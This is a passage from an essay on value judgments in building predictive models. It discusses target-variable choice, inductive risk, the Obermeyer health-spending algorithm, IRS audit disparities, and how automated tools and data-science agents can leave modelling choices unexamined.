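# Value judgments in predictive modelling, and what happens to them when the work is automated

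## How a predictive model is built, and when a choice in it is a value judgment

A predictive model is a rule, fitted to past records, that estimates something unknown about a new case, such as whether a borrower will repay, whether a scan shows cancer, or whether a patient will be in hospital next winter. Banks, hospitals, courts and employers act on these estimates, so the people who build a model influence who gets a loan, a treatment or a job. Much of the building is technical, but some of it consists of value judgments, meaning decisions about whose interests count and for how much. Analysts used to make these judgments themselves as they worked. Software now does a growing part of that work, from tools that compare many candidate models to language models that write the entire analysis.

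Suppose a health system with 50,000 patients runs an extra-care programme with 1,000 places. Nurses phone the enrolled patients every week, arrange their appointments and check their medicines. The managers want a model to help them choose which patients to enrol.

### From goal to action

The usual method is supervised learning, in which a computer learns from past cases with known outcomes. The work starts from a goal, here to give the places to the patients who need them most. Need is a construct, something one wants to know but cannot observe directly. The team therefore has to choose a target variable, the recorded quantity that the model will learn to predict. It could be each patient's medical spending next year, the number of emergency admissions, or a count of active chronic illnesses. A target variable that stands in for a construct is called a proxy target. Passi and Barocas (2019)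 point out in *Problem Formulation and Fairness* that the most widely adopted manual for such projects tells analysts to convert their objective into a prediction problem but leaves almost entirely unspecified how to do so.

Next the team chooses which patients and which years of records to use. It also chooses the features, which are the inputs the model uses to make its prediction, such as age, diagnoses, prescriptions and past admissions. Each past patient $t$ then supplies a list of features $x_t$ and a value $y_t$ of the target variable.

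Training comes after that. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, describes it as the search for a stand-in. Modellers assume that some unknown function $f$ maps every patient's features to the correct outcome. They choose a family of candidate functions, for instance weighted sums or decision trees, and look within it for the function $g$ that comes closest to $f$. The adjustable numbers inside $g$ are its parameters, $\theta$. A loss function $L$ puts a price on each error, and the learning algorithm looks for the parameters that make the total price smallest:

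$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{t=1}^{N} L\big(y_t,\; g(x_t \mid \theta)\big)$$

The loss can weight some errors more heavily than others. A model that predicts whether a patient will have an emergency admission next year can raise a false alarm (a false positive) or miss a real case (a false negative). If the modeller gives a miss ten times the weight of a false alarm, the same records will yield a different model than they would with equal weights.

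Teams usually train several candidate models and compare them on records held back from training. The metric is the number they use to compare the models. Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is the most familiar metric, but it can mislead. If five patients in a hundred have an emergency admission, a model that predicts "no" for everybody is 95% accurate but identifies none of the five. The last step is to set the decision threshold, the score at or above which a prediction triggers an action. With a threshold of 0.4, a patient who scores 0.41 is offered a place and a patient who scores 0.39 gets ordinary care.

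In practice, teams don't always follow this order. A team that cannot predict its first target variable well enough will often go back and pick another.

### A test for value-laden choices

Even a small project involves dozens of choices, and nobody can hold an ethical debate about each. A choice is value-laden when both the data cannot settle it and its options affect people's interests differently. Karaca borrows the phrase "epistemically unforced" for the first condition, meaning that the evidence gives no decisive reason to prefer one option over all the others. The second condition depends on who would gain and who would lose if the team chose differently.

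The choice of what counts as need easily meets the test for a value judgment. The team could train one model to predict next year's spending and another to predict active chronic illnesses, and each might predict its own target variable very well. Their accuracy wouldn't show which target variable is closer to need, because each model is scored against a different one. The two targets also favour different patients. A patient with an expensive hip replacement already scheduled ranks high on spending, while a patient with diabetes, heart failure and no easy way to reach a clinic may rank low on spending and high on illness.

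The solver is the numerical routine that carries out the minimisation in the formula above. For many standard models, such as logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, the total loss has a single lowest point. Any solver that runs to completion reaches it, and the scores agree to several decimal places. If a solver stops early, its higher loss shows this. The data therefore settle the choice of solver, and hardly any patient's place depends on it, so it fails the test for a value judgment, or mostly fails it. Neural networks have many low points, and two solvers, or two random starting values, can produce models with about the same loss but noticeably different scores for the same patient. Choosing a solver or starting value then means choosing between equally good models, which is a different kind of choice.

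Handling missing values is partly a technical choice and partly a value judgment. Suppose 30% of the records lack a result for HbA1c, a blood test that shows how well a patient's diabetes is under control. The team can drop those records, fill each blank with the median, estimate the missing values from other features, or add a feature that marks the result as absent. To compare ways of filling the blanks, the team can hide some known results and see which method recovers them best. But that check only covers patients who had the test, and people often lack a result because they seldom see a doctor. Filling their blanks with the median makes an untreated diabetic look average, which lowers the score and may deny that patient a place. Dropping the records removes such patients from training. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, describes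 the same tension in medical data generally, where records from an underserved area make a dataset more representative but also fill it with gaps, so a team may have to give up some data quality for representativeness or the reverse.

Whether this choice is value-laden therefore depends on whose records have gaps. The choice is close to technical if a laboratory machine broke down for a week and the gaps fall on patients more or less at random, but it is value-laden if they cluster among poorer or more remote patients. The team can usually tell which is the case from a table of missing results by patient group, which takes a few minutes to make.

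Ratti uses "value-laden" more broadly, for any technical choice that promotes a quality the builder thinks desirable. This includes purely scientific qualities such as parsimony, which a modeller might measure by elapsed time, arithmetic operations or passes through the data. In this sense, even the choice of solver is value-laden. The narrower sense is closer to Biddle's concern in *On Predicting Recidivism* (2020), which argues that designing these systems requires human decisions about tradeoffs, many with significant and sometimes unequal effects on people's lives.

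### Inductive risk and Jeffrey's reply

The two-part test closely resembles an older argument about science in general. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, started from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job. Because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and the strength required depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, we demand far more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of such a mistake inductive risk.

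Rudner placed the value judgment at the end of an inquiry, when a hypothesis is accepted. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, found it much earlier, in the choice of method, the description of the data and the interpretation. Her best example comes from a study of rats dosed with dioxin, which toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978 and regulators came to rely on. Pathologists read the slides of the female rats' livers three times, for reports in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours. In the last round seven experts could not agree and resorted to majority votes. Calling every borderline lesion harmless makes dioxin look safer and may harm public health, while calling them all cancerous makes it look more dangerous and may harm industry. People who later use the tumour count treat it as data. The target variable in a hospital database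 has a similar history, since a doctor had to decide whether a borderline patient got the diagnosis code.

Douglas argues that values belong in scientific decisions, except where there is almost no chance of error or where an error would affect nothing outside the research itself. These exceptions match the two halves of the test above fairly well, and the choice of solver for a simple model nearly meets both.

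Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed with Rudner that accepting a hypothesis requires value judgments, but concluded that scientists should therefore stop accepting hypotheses. His reason was that people use the same hypothesis to make many different decisions. A physician about to inoculate a child needs more confidence that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus than a vet about to inoculate a monkey, so no single decision to accept or reject the claim suits both. The scientist should give them both the same probability and let each weigh the consequences. Rudner had already objected that reporting a probability of *p* means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is *p*. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either. He conceded that this objection was one of the strongest against his view and that such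 difficulties might be fatal to it, but he thought they could not save Rudner's.

A predictive model looks like Jeffrey's ideal scientist. It outputs a probability, such as 0.3, and other people decide what to do with it. A programme that offers cheap phone calls might act on that score, while one that offers a scarce course of home visits might require 0.6. Jeffrey's advice to leave the decision to others is sound for the choice of threshold. Karaca, who otherwise sides with Rudner and Douglas, also concedes to Jeffrey that checking a model's predictions against the outcomes in a given set of test records involves no social values.

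The reply fails for choices made before the model produces a score. By then, the team has already chosen which outcome the probability refers to. The physician and the vet disagree about consequences, but they ask about the same hypothesis. A manager who cares about illness but receives the probability of high spending can't fix the mismatch by moving the threshold, because that changes how many patients get a place, not how they rank.

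The choice of features raises a similar difficulty. Jeffrey wanted probabilities relative to the currently available evidence, and in a pipeline the builder decides what that evidence is. The same patient might score 0.2 in a model that uses billing records and 0.5 in one that also uses prescriptions, and both models could be well calibrated, meaning that among patients who score 0.2, about 20% go on to have the outcome. According to *Cost-Aware Calibration of Classifiers*, many supervised methods give poorly calibrated probabilities, and the usual corrections weigh overprediction and underprediction equally although their consequences for patients differ. If the modeller weights misses more heavily than false alarms in the loss function, as Karaca says modellers do for cancer, a value judgment has already shaped the parameters that produce the score.

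A defender of Jeffrey could ask the team to predict several target variables and give the managers all the probabilities. This would usefully widen the managers' choice, but somebody would still have to choose the variables, and could choose only from outcomes that the hospital happened to record.

Philosophers have not settled the wider dispute. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's original argument is flawed, but offers a new argument for its conclusion as applied to scientists who advise policy makers. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, concede that a recent critic defeats some versions of the argument but hold that inquiry involves tradeoffs that no formal method can resolve. A model builder can leave open what scientists as such ought to do, but the extra-care model still needs a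 target variable before it can produce any output.

### Who settles a choice when software does the work

Two kinds of software now automate parts of the sequence. Automated machine learning (AutoML) searches over data preparation, model types and settings to maximise a metric on a given target variable. A data-science agent is a language model that plans, writes and runs analysis code, then revises it based on the results. The survey *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (2025) covered 45 such systems. With either kind of software, each choice in the pipeline is still made, and this can happen in four ways.

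- Left to the user: the tool needs an answer from a person. An AutoML tool has to know which column is the target variable.
- Set by a default: the tool applies the option that its makers provided for users who specify nothing, for instance to fill every blank HbA1c result with the median.
- Chosen by search: the software tries several options and keeps the one with the best value of the metric, as when it prefers decision trees to a weighted sum.
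- Chosen by the agent: the language model picks an option while it writes the code, with or without a stated reason. It might drop every patient with less than a year of records.

Automated search deserves some suspicion because the software ranks the available options by a metric and returns a winner even when the data cannot settle the question. For example, a search over ways to fill in missing values will pick the one that best suits the average patient in the test records.

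A choice vanishes when it is still made but nobody responsible considers it. This does not depend only on whether the tool supplies a default or leaves the choice to the user. A manager who reads the default for missing values, thinks about the patients whose values are missing and keeps the default has made a choice. But if the manager picks spending as the target variable because it is the only column without gaps, that choice has vanished, even though the tool left it to the user. Rudner warned in 1953 against making value decisions "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly", and Douglas observed that researchers mostly take their significance level from the tradition of their field or from their statistics package.

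Passi and Barocas followed a data science team at a company that sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan. The team wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads. It equated quality with whether a dealer would finance the person, but few dealers shared their decisions, so it switched to predicting whether the person's credit score was above 500. The first formulation would have sent each applicant to the dealer most likely to lend, whereas under the second, applicants below 500 might never reach a dealer. Passi and Barocas do not think the first was plainly fairer, since it would have reproduced the dealers' existing biases. They found that the team never explicitly debated the ethics, and that the available data and the price of more data mostly determined the choice.

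Ratti is reassured by the number of judgments that go into a model, because making them keeps scientists at least partly in control of systems whose inner workings they cannot follow. But scientists keep that control only if they make the judgments themselves. Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026), in *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, describe a "responsibility gap" in agents that turn raw data and a plain-language request into a finished script: the person who made the request may never see the design choices in the script. Most agent-based systems also have no systematic way to assess individual decisions beyond the final metric, according to *A Framework for Assessing AI Agent Decisions and Outcomes in AutoML Pipelines* (2026). A programme manager who asks such an agent for a model to find the patients who most need extra care will get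 a working script, but may never read the definition of need it uses.

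## Choosing what the model predicts

Every model for the extra-care programme contains a definition of need, even if nobody wrote it down. The definition is the rule that turns the hospital's records into the column of numbers the model learns to predict. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, call the choice of this column perhaps the most important decision in developing a prediction algorithm.

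### Why test accuracy cannot check the target

Write $Y^*$ for the construct, here a patient's actual need for care. Nobody records it. The hospital does record outcomes such as bills, admissions, diagnoses and blood tests, and $U$ stands for all of these together. A rule $g$ turns them into one proxy target $Y$, and a model $f$ predicts that target from the features $X$:

$$Y = g(U), \qquad f(X) \approx Y$$

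The earlier training formula used $g$ for the fitted model. From here on, $f$ is the fitted model and $g$ is the rule that makes the target. If the team picks next year's spending as the target, $g$ adds up each patient's bills for that year and uses nothing else in $U$.

To score $f$, the team takes $n$ patients whom it held back from training and averages the loss:

$$\text{test error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(Y_i,\, f(X_i)\big)$$

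Both numbers inside the loss sit in a file, so anyone can do the sum. A score for $g$ would have to compare $Y_i$ with $Y^*_i$, and no file contains $Y^*_i$. For a single patient, the whole miss splits into two parts:

$$Y^* - f(X) = \underbrace{(Y^* - Y)}_{\text{due to } g} + \underbrace{(Y - f(X))}_{\text{due to } f}$$

Test error measures only the part of the error due to $f$, which is the gap between the prediction and the target. Suppose we could measure need on a scale from 0 to 100. A patient's need is 80, the target records it as 50, and the model predicts 52. The test error is 2, although the prediction is 28 points below the patient's need. A model that matched the target better and predicted exactly 50 would have no test error, but its prediction would be 30 points too low.

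The same reasoning applies to groups. Suppose patients with the same score later spend the same amount on average, whichever group they belong to. If one group is still sicker at that score, the whole difference comes from the gap between $Y^*$ and $Y$. An AutoML search starts after the target column exists, so it can change $f$ but not this gap.

More test data doesn't help either. Passi and Barocas point out that the same process usually labels both the training records and the test records. If that process mislabels some people, the model reproduces the mistake and its wrong predictions count as correct on the test.

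Researchers can get some evidence about $g$ when a better measure exists for a few people. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed a data scientist at an online tutoring company who wanted to know pupils' reading ability but had test scores from only a small fraction of schools. The team used pupils' behaviour in an early lesson as a stand-in and checked it against the scores it had. Such a check is worth doing where possible, but it still depends on somebody's decision that the reading test is the better measure.

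### The choices inside the rule

The first decision is which construct to predict. The managers said "need", but a programme exists to help people, and weekly phone calls do not always help the sickest patients most. Finding the patients who would gain most is a causal question, because it requires comparing what would happen to the same patient with and without the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues observe that health systems avoid this question by assuming that those with the greatest needs will benefit most. That assumption seems fair for a patient who keeps missing appointments, but much weaker for one who is close to death.

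Next the team picks an outcome for the model to predict. Guerdan and colleagues gave their healthcare interviewees an exercise in which an emergency department wants to predict "medical acuity", roughly how seriously ill a patient is. The records contained five candidate outcomes: admission to hospital, a return to the emergency room within three days, death in hospital, a 12-hour stay, and a move to intensive care within 12 hours. One participant objected to length of stay, since a patient may wait 12 hours only because the department is crowded or short of staff. A model trained on that target would reflect staffing as well as illness.

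The time horizon also changes who ranks high. A three-month target favours patients who are close to a crisis, while a five-year target favours those with slow diseases, such as early kidney failure, whom good care might help a great deal, but slowly. One of the Guerdan interviewees matched the horizon to the size of the intervention, reasoning that a small change to a lesson should show up in that lesson and a large change to the course should show up in end-of-year results. For the extra-care programme, this would mean asking how soon a nurse's calls could plausibly make a difference.

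Many teams then turn a quantity into a yes or no, for instance by calling anyone who costs more than $20,000 a high-cost patient. This cut-off is easy to confuse with the decision threshold, which managers apply to finished scores and can change at any time. Teams apply the cut-off to the records before training, so the model never learns the difference between a patient who costs $21,000 and one who costs $200,000. The cut-off can also reverse a ranking. For example, one patient might have a 60% chance of a single emergency admission and another a 30% chance of six. A model that predicts whether there will be any admission ranks the first patient higher. A model that predicts the number of admissions gives 0.6 for the first patient and 1.8 for the second, so it ranks the second higher.

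Lastly, the team may combine several outcomes. A simple version is a weighted sum:

$$Y = w_1 \cdot \text{admissions} + w_2 \cdot \text{chronic illnesses}$$

With equal weights, a patient with three admissions and one illness ties with one who has four illnesses and no admissions. Doubling $w_1$, the weight on admissions, puts the first patient ahead. Data cannot determine the right weights, because they express how much one kind of trouble matters compared with another.

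Combining several variables into one measure can be ingenious and still require strong assumptions. A data scientist interviewed by Guerdan and colleagues wanted to measure the "academic work ethic" of new college students. The team predicted each student's school grades from standardised test scores and treated grades below the prediction as a sign of low effort. Students with low values were more willing to copy homework, and the measure correlated with who stayed on and graduated. But a student whose grades fell because of illness or an evening job would get the same low value as one who didn't try.

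### Three faults in the records

A target can misrepresent the construct in many ways, and three of them are both common and hard to see from inside the data.

One problem is measurement error that differs by group. If the errors for one group run mostly in one direction, they move that group up or down the ranking, whereas random errors make the ranking less precise. Passi and Barocas give the example of using arrests as a stand-in for crime. If the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the labels exaggerate that group's offending.

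Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, deliberately damaged training data to measure how much discrimination resulted. They used seven datasets common in fairness research, five of tables and two of medical images. They removed some of the disadvantaged group's records, or changed some of its favourable labels to unfavourable ones, and varied how clearly the features revealed group membership. Removing records led to less discrimination than researchers commonly assume, but wrong labels combined with revealing features could do far more damage. This makes sense, since a model can learn that a group's labels run low only if it can tell who is in the group. Ceccon and colleagues could see the harm because they left the test labels unchanged, whereas an ordinary project has no undamaged labels to test against.

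Another fault arises when the outcome is known only for people whom somebody selected, which researchers call the selective labels problem. A bank, for example, learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan. One data scientist whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed had built a model to flag patients at risk of coeliac disease in a general clinic. The model predicted test results well, but the data scientist then realised that doctors had ordered the test only for patients who already looked ill, while the clinic meant to use the model on everybody. The team could find no way round this and dropped the project. The extra-care team would face the same difficulty if it chose "badly controlled diabetes" as its target and counted everyone without an HbA1c result as healthy, because the model would learn to predict that people who avoid doctors are well.

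Treatment can also alter the outcome. Suppose a frail patient got a place last year, and the nurse's calls prevented any hospital admissions. A model trained on such records learns that frail patients like this one are low-risk, and may give the place to someone else. The better the programme works, the more the records understate its patients' need. Obermeyer and colleagues had to run several checks to rule out a large effect of this kind before they could use patients' later health to judge an algorithm. A team can sometimes avoid this problem by training on records from before the programme began.

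### Health spending as a stand-in for need

Obermeyer and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that chose patients for a programme very like the invented one here, at a hospital of about the same size. The algorithm predicted each patient's total medical spending from the previous year's insurance claims and did not use race. The hospital automatically identified everyone above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme, and asked family doctors to consider everyone above the 55th. The data covered 6,079 patients who described themselves as Black and 43,539 who described themselves as White, between 2013 and 2015. By industry estimates, similar tools scored roughly 200 million people a year in the United States.

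Outside researchers can rarely see a commercial algorithm's target. These researchers had the inputs, the scores, the target and the patients' later health, so they could check the scores against both spending and illness.

The algorithm looked fair when judged by spending, but not when judged by illness. Among patients at the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse diabetes, worse kidney function and more severe anaemia than White patients with the same score.

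The two results fit together because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. For a given number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year. Everyone in the data had insurance, so lack of cover doesn't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues cite research on other possible causes, including transport, demands from work and children, distrust of the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients. Whatever the causes, an accurate forecast of spending had to understate how ill these patients were. This is the gap between $Y^*$ and $Y$ in the equation above, and a more accurate $f$ would not have closed it.

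The researchers simulated a fairer list to estimate the effect on places. They replaced healthier White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until patients on either side of the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the cutoff from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Spending was a defensible choice. The programme aimed partly to save money, insurance claims record costs well, and sicker people do cost more on average. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, it also scored them on how well they predicted cost. But such programmes do not reduce spending overall. They mainly prevent the crises that put people in hospital, and increase spending on things like primary care. On that view, a better target would be avoidable cost, meaning the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, or some direct measure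 of health.

The researchers therefore trained three new models on the same patients, changing only the target. The table shows what each model's top 3% of patients accounted for in records not used for training.

| Target | Share of all spending | Share of avoidable spending | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
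| Avoidable spending | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the outcome it was trained to predict, so choosing between them on accuracy would have favoured whichever outcome was used to measure it. The models also predicted one another's outcomes reasonably well. On any given outcome, their results differ by no more than 4.4 percentage points, yet the Black share of the top group nearly doubles from one model to another.

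The count of chronic conditions is also only a recorded outcome. It gives mild arthritis the same weight as heart failure, and it misses undiagnosed illness. Where Black patients see doctors less often, it probably understates how ill they are. The blood tests and blood pressure readings support the same conclusion as the count, which makes the finding much harder to dismiss.

The doctors who made the final decisions did not correct much of the problem either. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. That share would have been 18.3% under a race-blind draw that followed the original scores, and 29.2% if the program had enrolled the patients with the worst predicted health.

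Obermeyer and colleagues took their analysis to the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the findings. By one measure, Black patients in that national data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the features and the training process but replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers then worked unpaid with the company on a better target for later versions.

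### Which unpaid tax to look for

Tax audits raise the same problem, except that a high score brings a burden instead of a benefit. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (*The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2025), Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined about 148 million US tax returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for the tax year 2014. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record race, so the researchers inferred it from names and neighbourhoods. They estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others.

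Much of this came from people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers that the IRS pays even to those who owe no tax. Software selects most of these audits. To find out why it selected so many Black claimants, the researchers needed to know how much tax everyone had underpaid, but ordinary audits reveal this only for the people audited. They avoided this selective labels problem by using nearly 72,000 audits of taxpayers the IRS had chosen at random.

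They used those data to simulate audit selection with two different targets. The first was all underpaid tax, from any source. The second was the amount of credit wrongly claimed, which public documents describe as the aim of the main IRS selection programme for these claimants. The IRS keeps the details of its software secret, so the simulated models only approximate it. Each simulation selected 1.45% of claimants, the same share that the IRS audited.

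| How claimants are selected | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True total underpayment | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The rows with true amounts show what a perfect model would select, one where $f(X) = Y$ for everyone, so any disparity in them comes from the choice of target. Even perfect prediction of overclaimed credits selects more Black claimants, while perfect prediction of total underpayment selects fewer. Prediction errors widen both disparities.

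The two targets lead a model to flag different mistakes. Large overclaims usually involve a child the taxpayer was not entitled to claim. These errors were more common on Black taxpayers' returns. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that the law is one reason, because an unmarried partner cannot claim the other partner's child, even while helping to support that child, and Black Americans marry at lower rates. The largest underpayments usually come from people who hide so much business income that they appear poor enough to qualify for the credit. These people were disproportionately not Black.

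Changing the target would raise costs nearly tenfold for the same number of audits, because an audit of a claimant with substantial business income cost the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. The extra underpayment detected would still far exceed the extra cost. The change would also reverse the racial disparity rather than removing it. Congress does not require the IRS to prioritize overclaimed credits over other underpayment, so the agency can choose whom to burden.

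The choice between predicting *whether* someone underpaid and predicting *how much* matters too, but its effect on racial disparity in audits is less clear. In the January 2023 version of their study, Elzayn and colleagues wrote that policies such as minimising audits that find nothing tend to raise Black taxpayers' audit rate. In the 2024 version, they compared models that predicted dollars with models that predicted whether an audit would find at least $100. The yes-or-no model selected relatively more Black claimants than the dollar model when predicting total underpayment, but relatively fewer when predicting overclaimed credits. They concluded that this choice does not explain the disparity they had observed.

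The pattern is clearer by income. Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, found that models that predict how much an audit would change a tax return select people with higher incomes than models that predict only whether it would change the return. Auditing those people costs more. A budget of about $125 million, roughly what the IRS had between 2010 and 2014, covered so few of these audits that they raised less revenue than the audits selected by the yes-or-no models. A team comparing prediction targets therefore has to compare them at its own budget.

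### How data scientists settle on a target

Data scientists rarely start with a list of possible targets. The car-loan team that Passi and Barocas followed moved from predicting the quality of its leads to predicting dealers' decisions and then credit scores, and each step made sense given the one before.

The cut-off of 500 came from market analysis and word of mouth in the business. The company had credit scores for only about a tenth of its leads, and its suppliers reported them in bands that did not line up. A single cut-off also let the team merge most of these bands. But the band from 476 to 525 straddled the cut-off, and it held many of the people whose cases mattered most. The best models did slightly better than a coin toss, and the company halted the project. Afterwards a business analyst attributed the failure to the difficulty of telling one low credit score from another, so even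 the explanation had replaced the original question with the stand-in.

Guerdan and colleagues found similar habits more widely. They interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, in late 2023. The sample is small and came through the researchers' own professional contacts, but the accounts are detailed. People rarely defined a construct and then collected data to measure it. They began with the data they had, tried a target, looked at the results and adjusted it. The researchers identified five criteria that guided the adjustments:

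- Validity, or how well the target captures what the team means. One participant spent 20 to 30 rounds with a vet refining the definition of an animal disease, and accepted that about 10% of cases would remain mislabelled.
- Simplicity. The head of an essay-scoring team gave up a target with several outcomes because it made the software unreliable.
- Predictability. A participant who wanted to predict complications of diabetes began with heart disease, found it hard to predict, and switched to kidney function.
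- Portability, meaning whether the target will work elsewhere. A veterinary team used coarse health information so that its model could run in different clinics.
- Resources. The tutoring company had few opportunities to test pupils, and its data scientist would not have recommended more tests even if they had been possible, because they take time from a crowded school calendar.

Participants did not weigh the criteria equally. Several had a fixed minimum for predictive performance, and one used 0.7 on a common scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Validity has no such number, and participants tended to relax it when another criterion was hard to meet. In the switch to kidney function, for example, some of the features were blood measurements closely related to the way the team defined kidney trouble, so the better result may have meant little. The participant accepted this because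 the project only aimed to demonstrate a method, and would have been stricter about a model for clinical use.

Guerdan and colleagues call this gradual loosening "standard erosion", and suggest that teams set a minimum for every criterion before they begin. They don't want teams to fix the target itself before seeing any data, because several of the best solutions came from working with the data. That seems right, but none of the five criteria directly covers who gains and who loses under one target compared with another, so setting a minimum for each would still leave this out. A spending target could meet all five well enough for most teams without making the hospital's patients any better off.

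### Comparing targets on the same people

A team can investigate that question with its own data in a few days. It lists every reasonably defensible target, including different horizons and cut-offs. It then trains one model per target on the same patients and features, and ranks the same people with each model. Here are six invented patients competing for three places, with invented predictions for next year.

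| Patient | Spending | Emergency admissions | Active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: hip replacement booked, otherwise well | **$42,000** | 0.2 | 1 |
| B: heart failure and diabetes, attends clinic | **$38,000** | **1.4** | **5** |
| C: on dialysis | **$61,000** | **1.1** | **4** |
| D: several illnesses, lives far from any clinic | $9,000 | 0.9 | **6** |
| E: severe asthma | $14,000 | **1.8** | 2 |
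| F: has not seen a doctor for three years | $1,000 | 0.2 | 1 |

Bold figures mark who gets a place. B and C get one under every target, so the team does not need to argue about them. The choice of target determines which of A, D and E gets the last place.

In the full programme, the team would compare the top 1,000 names on each list. A high overall correlation between the lists can hide differences at the top. In the Obermeyer study, the predictions were all highly correlated, but the people ranked highest still differed. If the spending list and the illness list share 620 names, 380 patients lose a place and 380 gain one when the target changes, and the team should count both groups by race, age, sex and district. It should also repeat the comparison with past patients ranked by their actual outcomes instead of predictions, as Elzayn and colleagues did. If those lists still differ, the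 difference comes from the choice of target and not from the models' errors.

Next, the team asks people who know the work about some of the patients who change places. It might draw 30 from each group, remove the names and scores, and ask nurses and doctors which patient in each pair they would enrol first and why. The reasons are the useful part. The head of the essay-scoring team interviewed by Guerdan and colleagues printed out pupils' essays and asked former teachers to explain each mark. In this example, a nurse might say that A needs a surgeon and a physiotherapist and would not benefit from weekly calls. That is a good argument against using spending as the target, and the team would not have found it by measuring accuracy.

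The reviewers should also see a few patients who rank low on every list. F may be healthy, or may have untreated diabetes that appears in no record. All three targets depend on contact with doctors, so comparing them can't show which is true, and someone would have to phone F to find out.

That leaves D and E. The nurses may prefer E, because regular calls could prevent asthma attacks, while the doctors prefer D, who is very ill and has nobody else looking after them. Both groups understand the cases, and neither is mistaken. The managers have to decide whether the programme is meant to prevent admissions or to reach the sickest people, and they should choose the target accordingly.

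## Choosing whose records and which features the model uses

Once the managers have chosen a target variable, the team decides which patients' records to use and which facts about each patient to include in the model. Analysts often make these choices in a line or two of code while tidying the data, and may not notice that these choices affect who gets care.

### Who gets into the data

Most projects begin with an eligibility rule. The extra-care team might keep only adults with at least 12 months of past records, because a shorter history gives the model little information. This removes people who recently moved to the area or changed insurer. The team might also require a full year of records after the prediction date, so that it can add up that year's spending or admissions. This removes everyone who died during that year, including some of the patients who most needed care.

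The effect depends on whether the team applies the rule to training, scoring or both. The model can still score a patient left out of training, although it has learned nothing from that patient's history, but a patient left out of scoring cannot get a place in the programme. If the team uses the same filter for both, a rule meant to tidy the training data also keeps people out of the programme.

Small groups raise a similar problem. Suppose 40 of the 50,000 patients speak Somali as their first language. The team might delete their records or merge the group into "other", since 40 records are too few for reliable estimates. Keeping the group separate would barely improve overall accuracy, because being wrong about all 40 patients would lower it by only 0.08 percentage points. Deleting the records may do little harm if these patients' illnesses follow the same patterns as everyone else's. Ceccon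 and colleagues could measure the effect of such deletions only because they kept the group in the test data, so a team that deletes the group from both the training and test data can't tell whether the deletion did harm.

Deleting incomplete rows can remove far more people. As before, 30% of patients have no result for HbA1c, the blood test for diabetes control. Suppose 10,000 patients live in remote villages and the rest in town.

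| | Town | Villages | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 40,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| No HbA1c result | 9,000 (22.5%) | 6,000 (60%) | 15,000 (30%) |
| Left after deletion | 31,000 | 4,000 | 35,000 |
| Share of the data before deletion | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Share of the data after deletion | 88.6% | 11.4% | 100% |

The villagers' share falls by almost half. The 4,000 who remain managed to reach a clinic for a blood test, so the model learns about remote patients from those with the best access to care.

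The losses grow quickly with the number of features. If each of ten features is missing for 5% of a group, and the gaps are independent, deleting every incomplete row removes 40% of that group. If each is missing for 10%, it removes 65%. *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values* gives the example of low-income patients, who more often lack the results of costly tests, which can make them less likely to qualify for early treatment.

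### Filling the gaps

Deletion also can't continue once the model is in use, because a patient without a blood test still needs a score. The team has to put something in the gap, and a good choice depends on why the value is missing. Statisticians distinguish three cases, using a scheme that Donald Rubin proposed about fifty years ago:

- Missing completely at random: the gap has nothing to do with the patient, as when a laboratory machine breaks down.
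- Missing at random: other recorded features explain the gap. Villagers get fewer tests, but a tested villager and an untested one with otherwise similar records have similar blood sugar.
- Missing not at random: the gap depends on the missing value itself, even after allowing for everything in the records. Some patients avoid the test because they fear the result.

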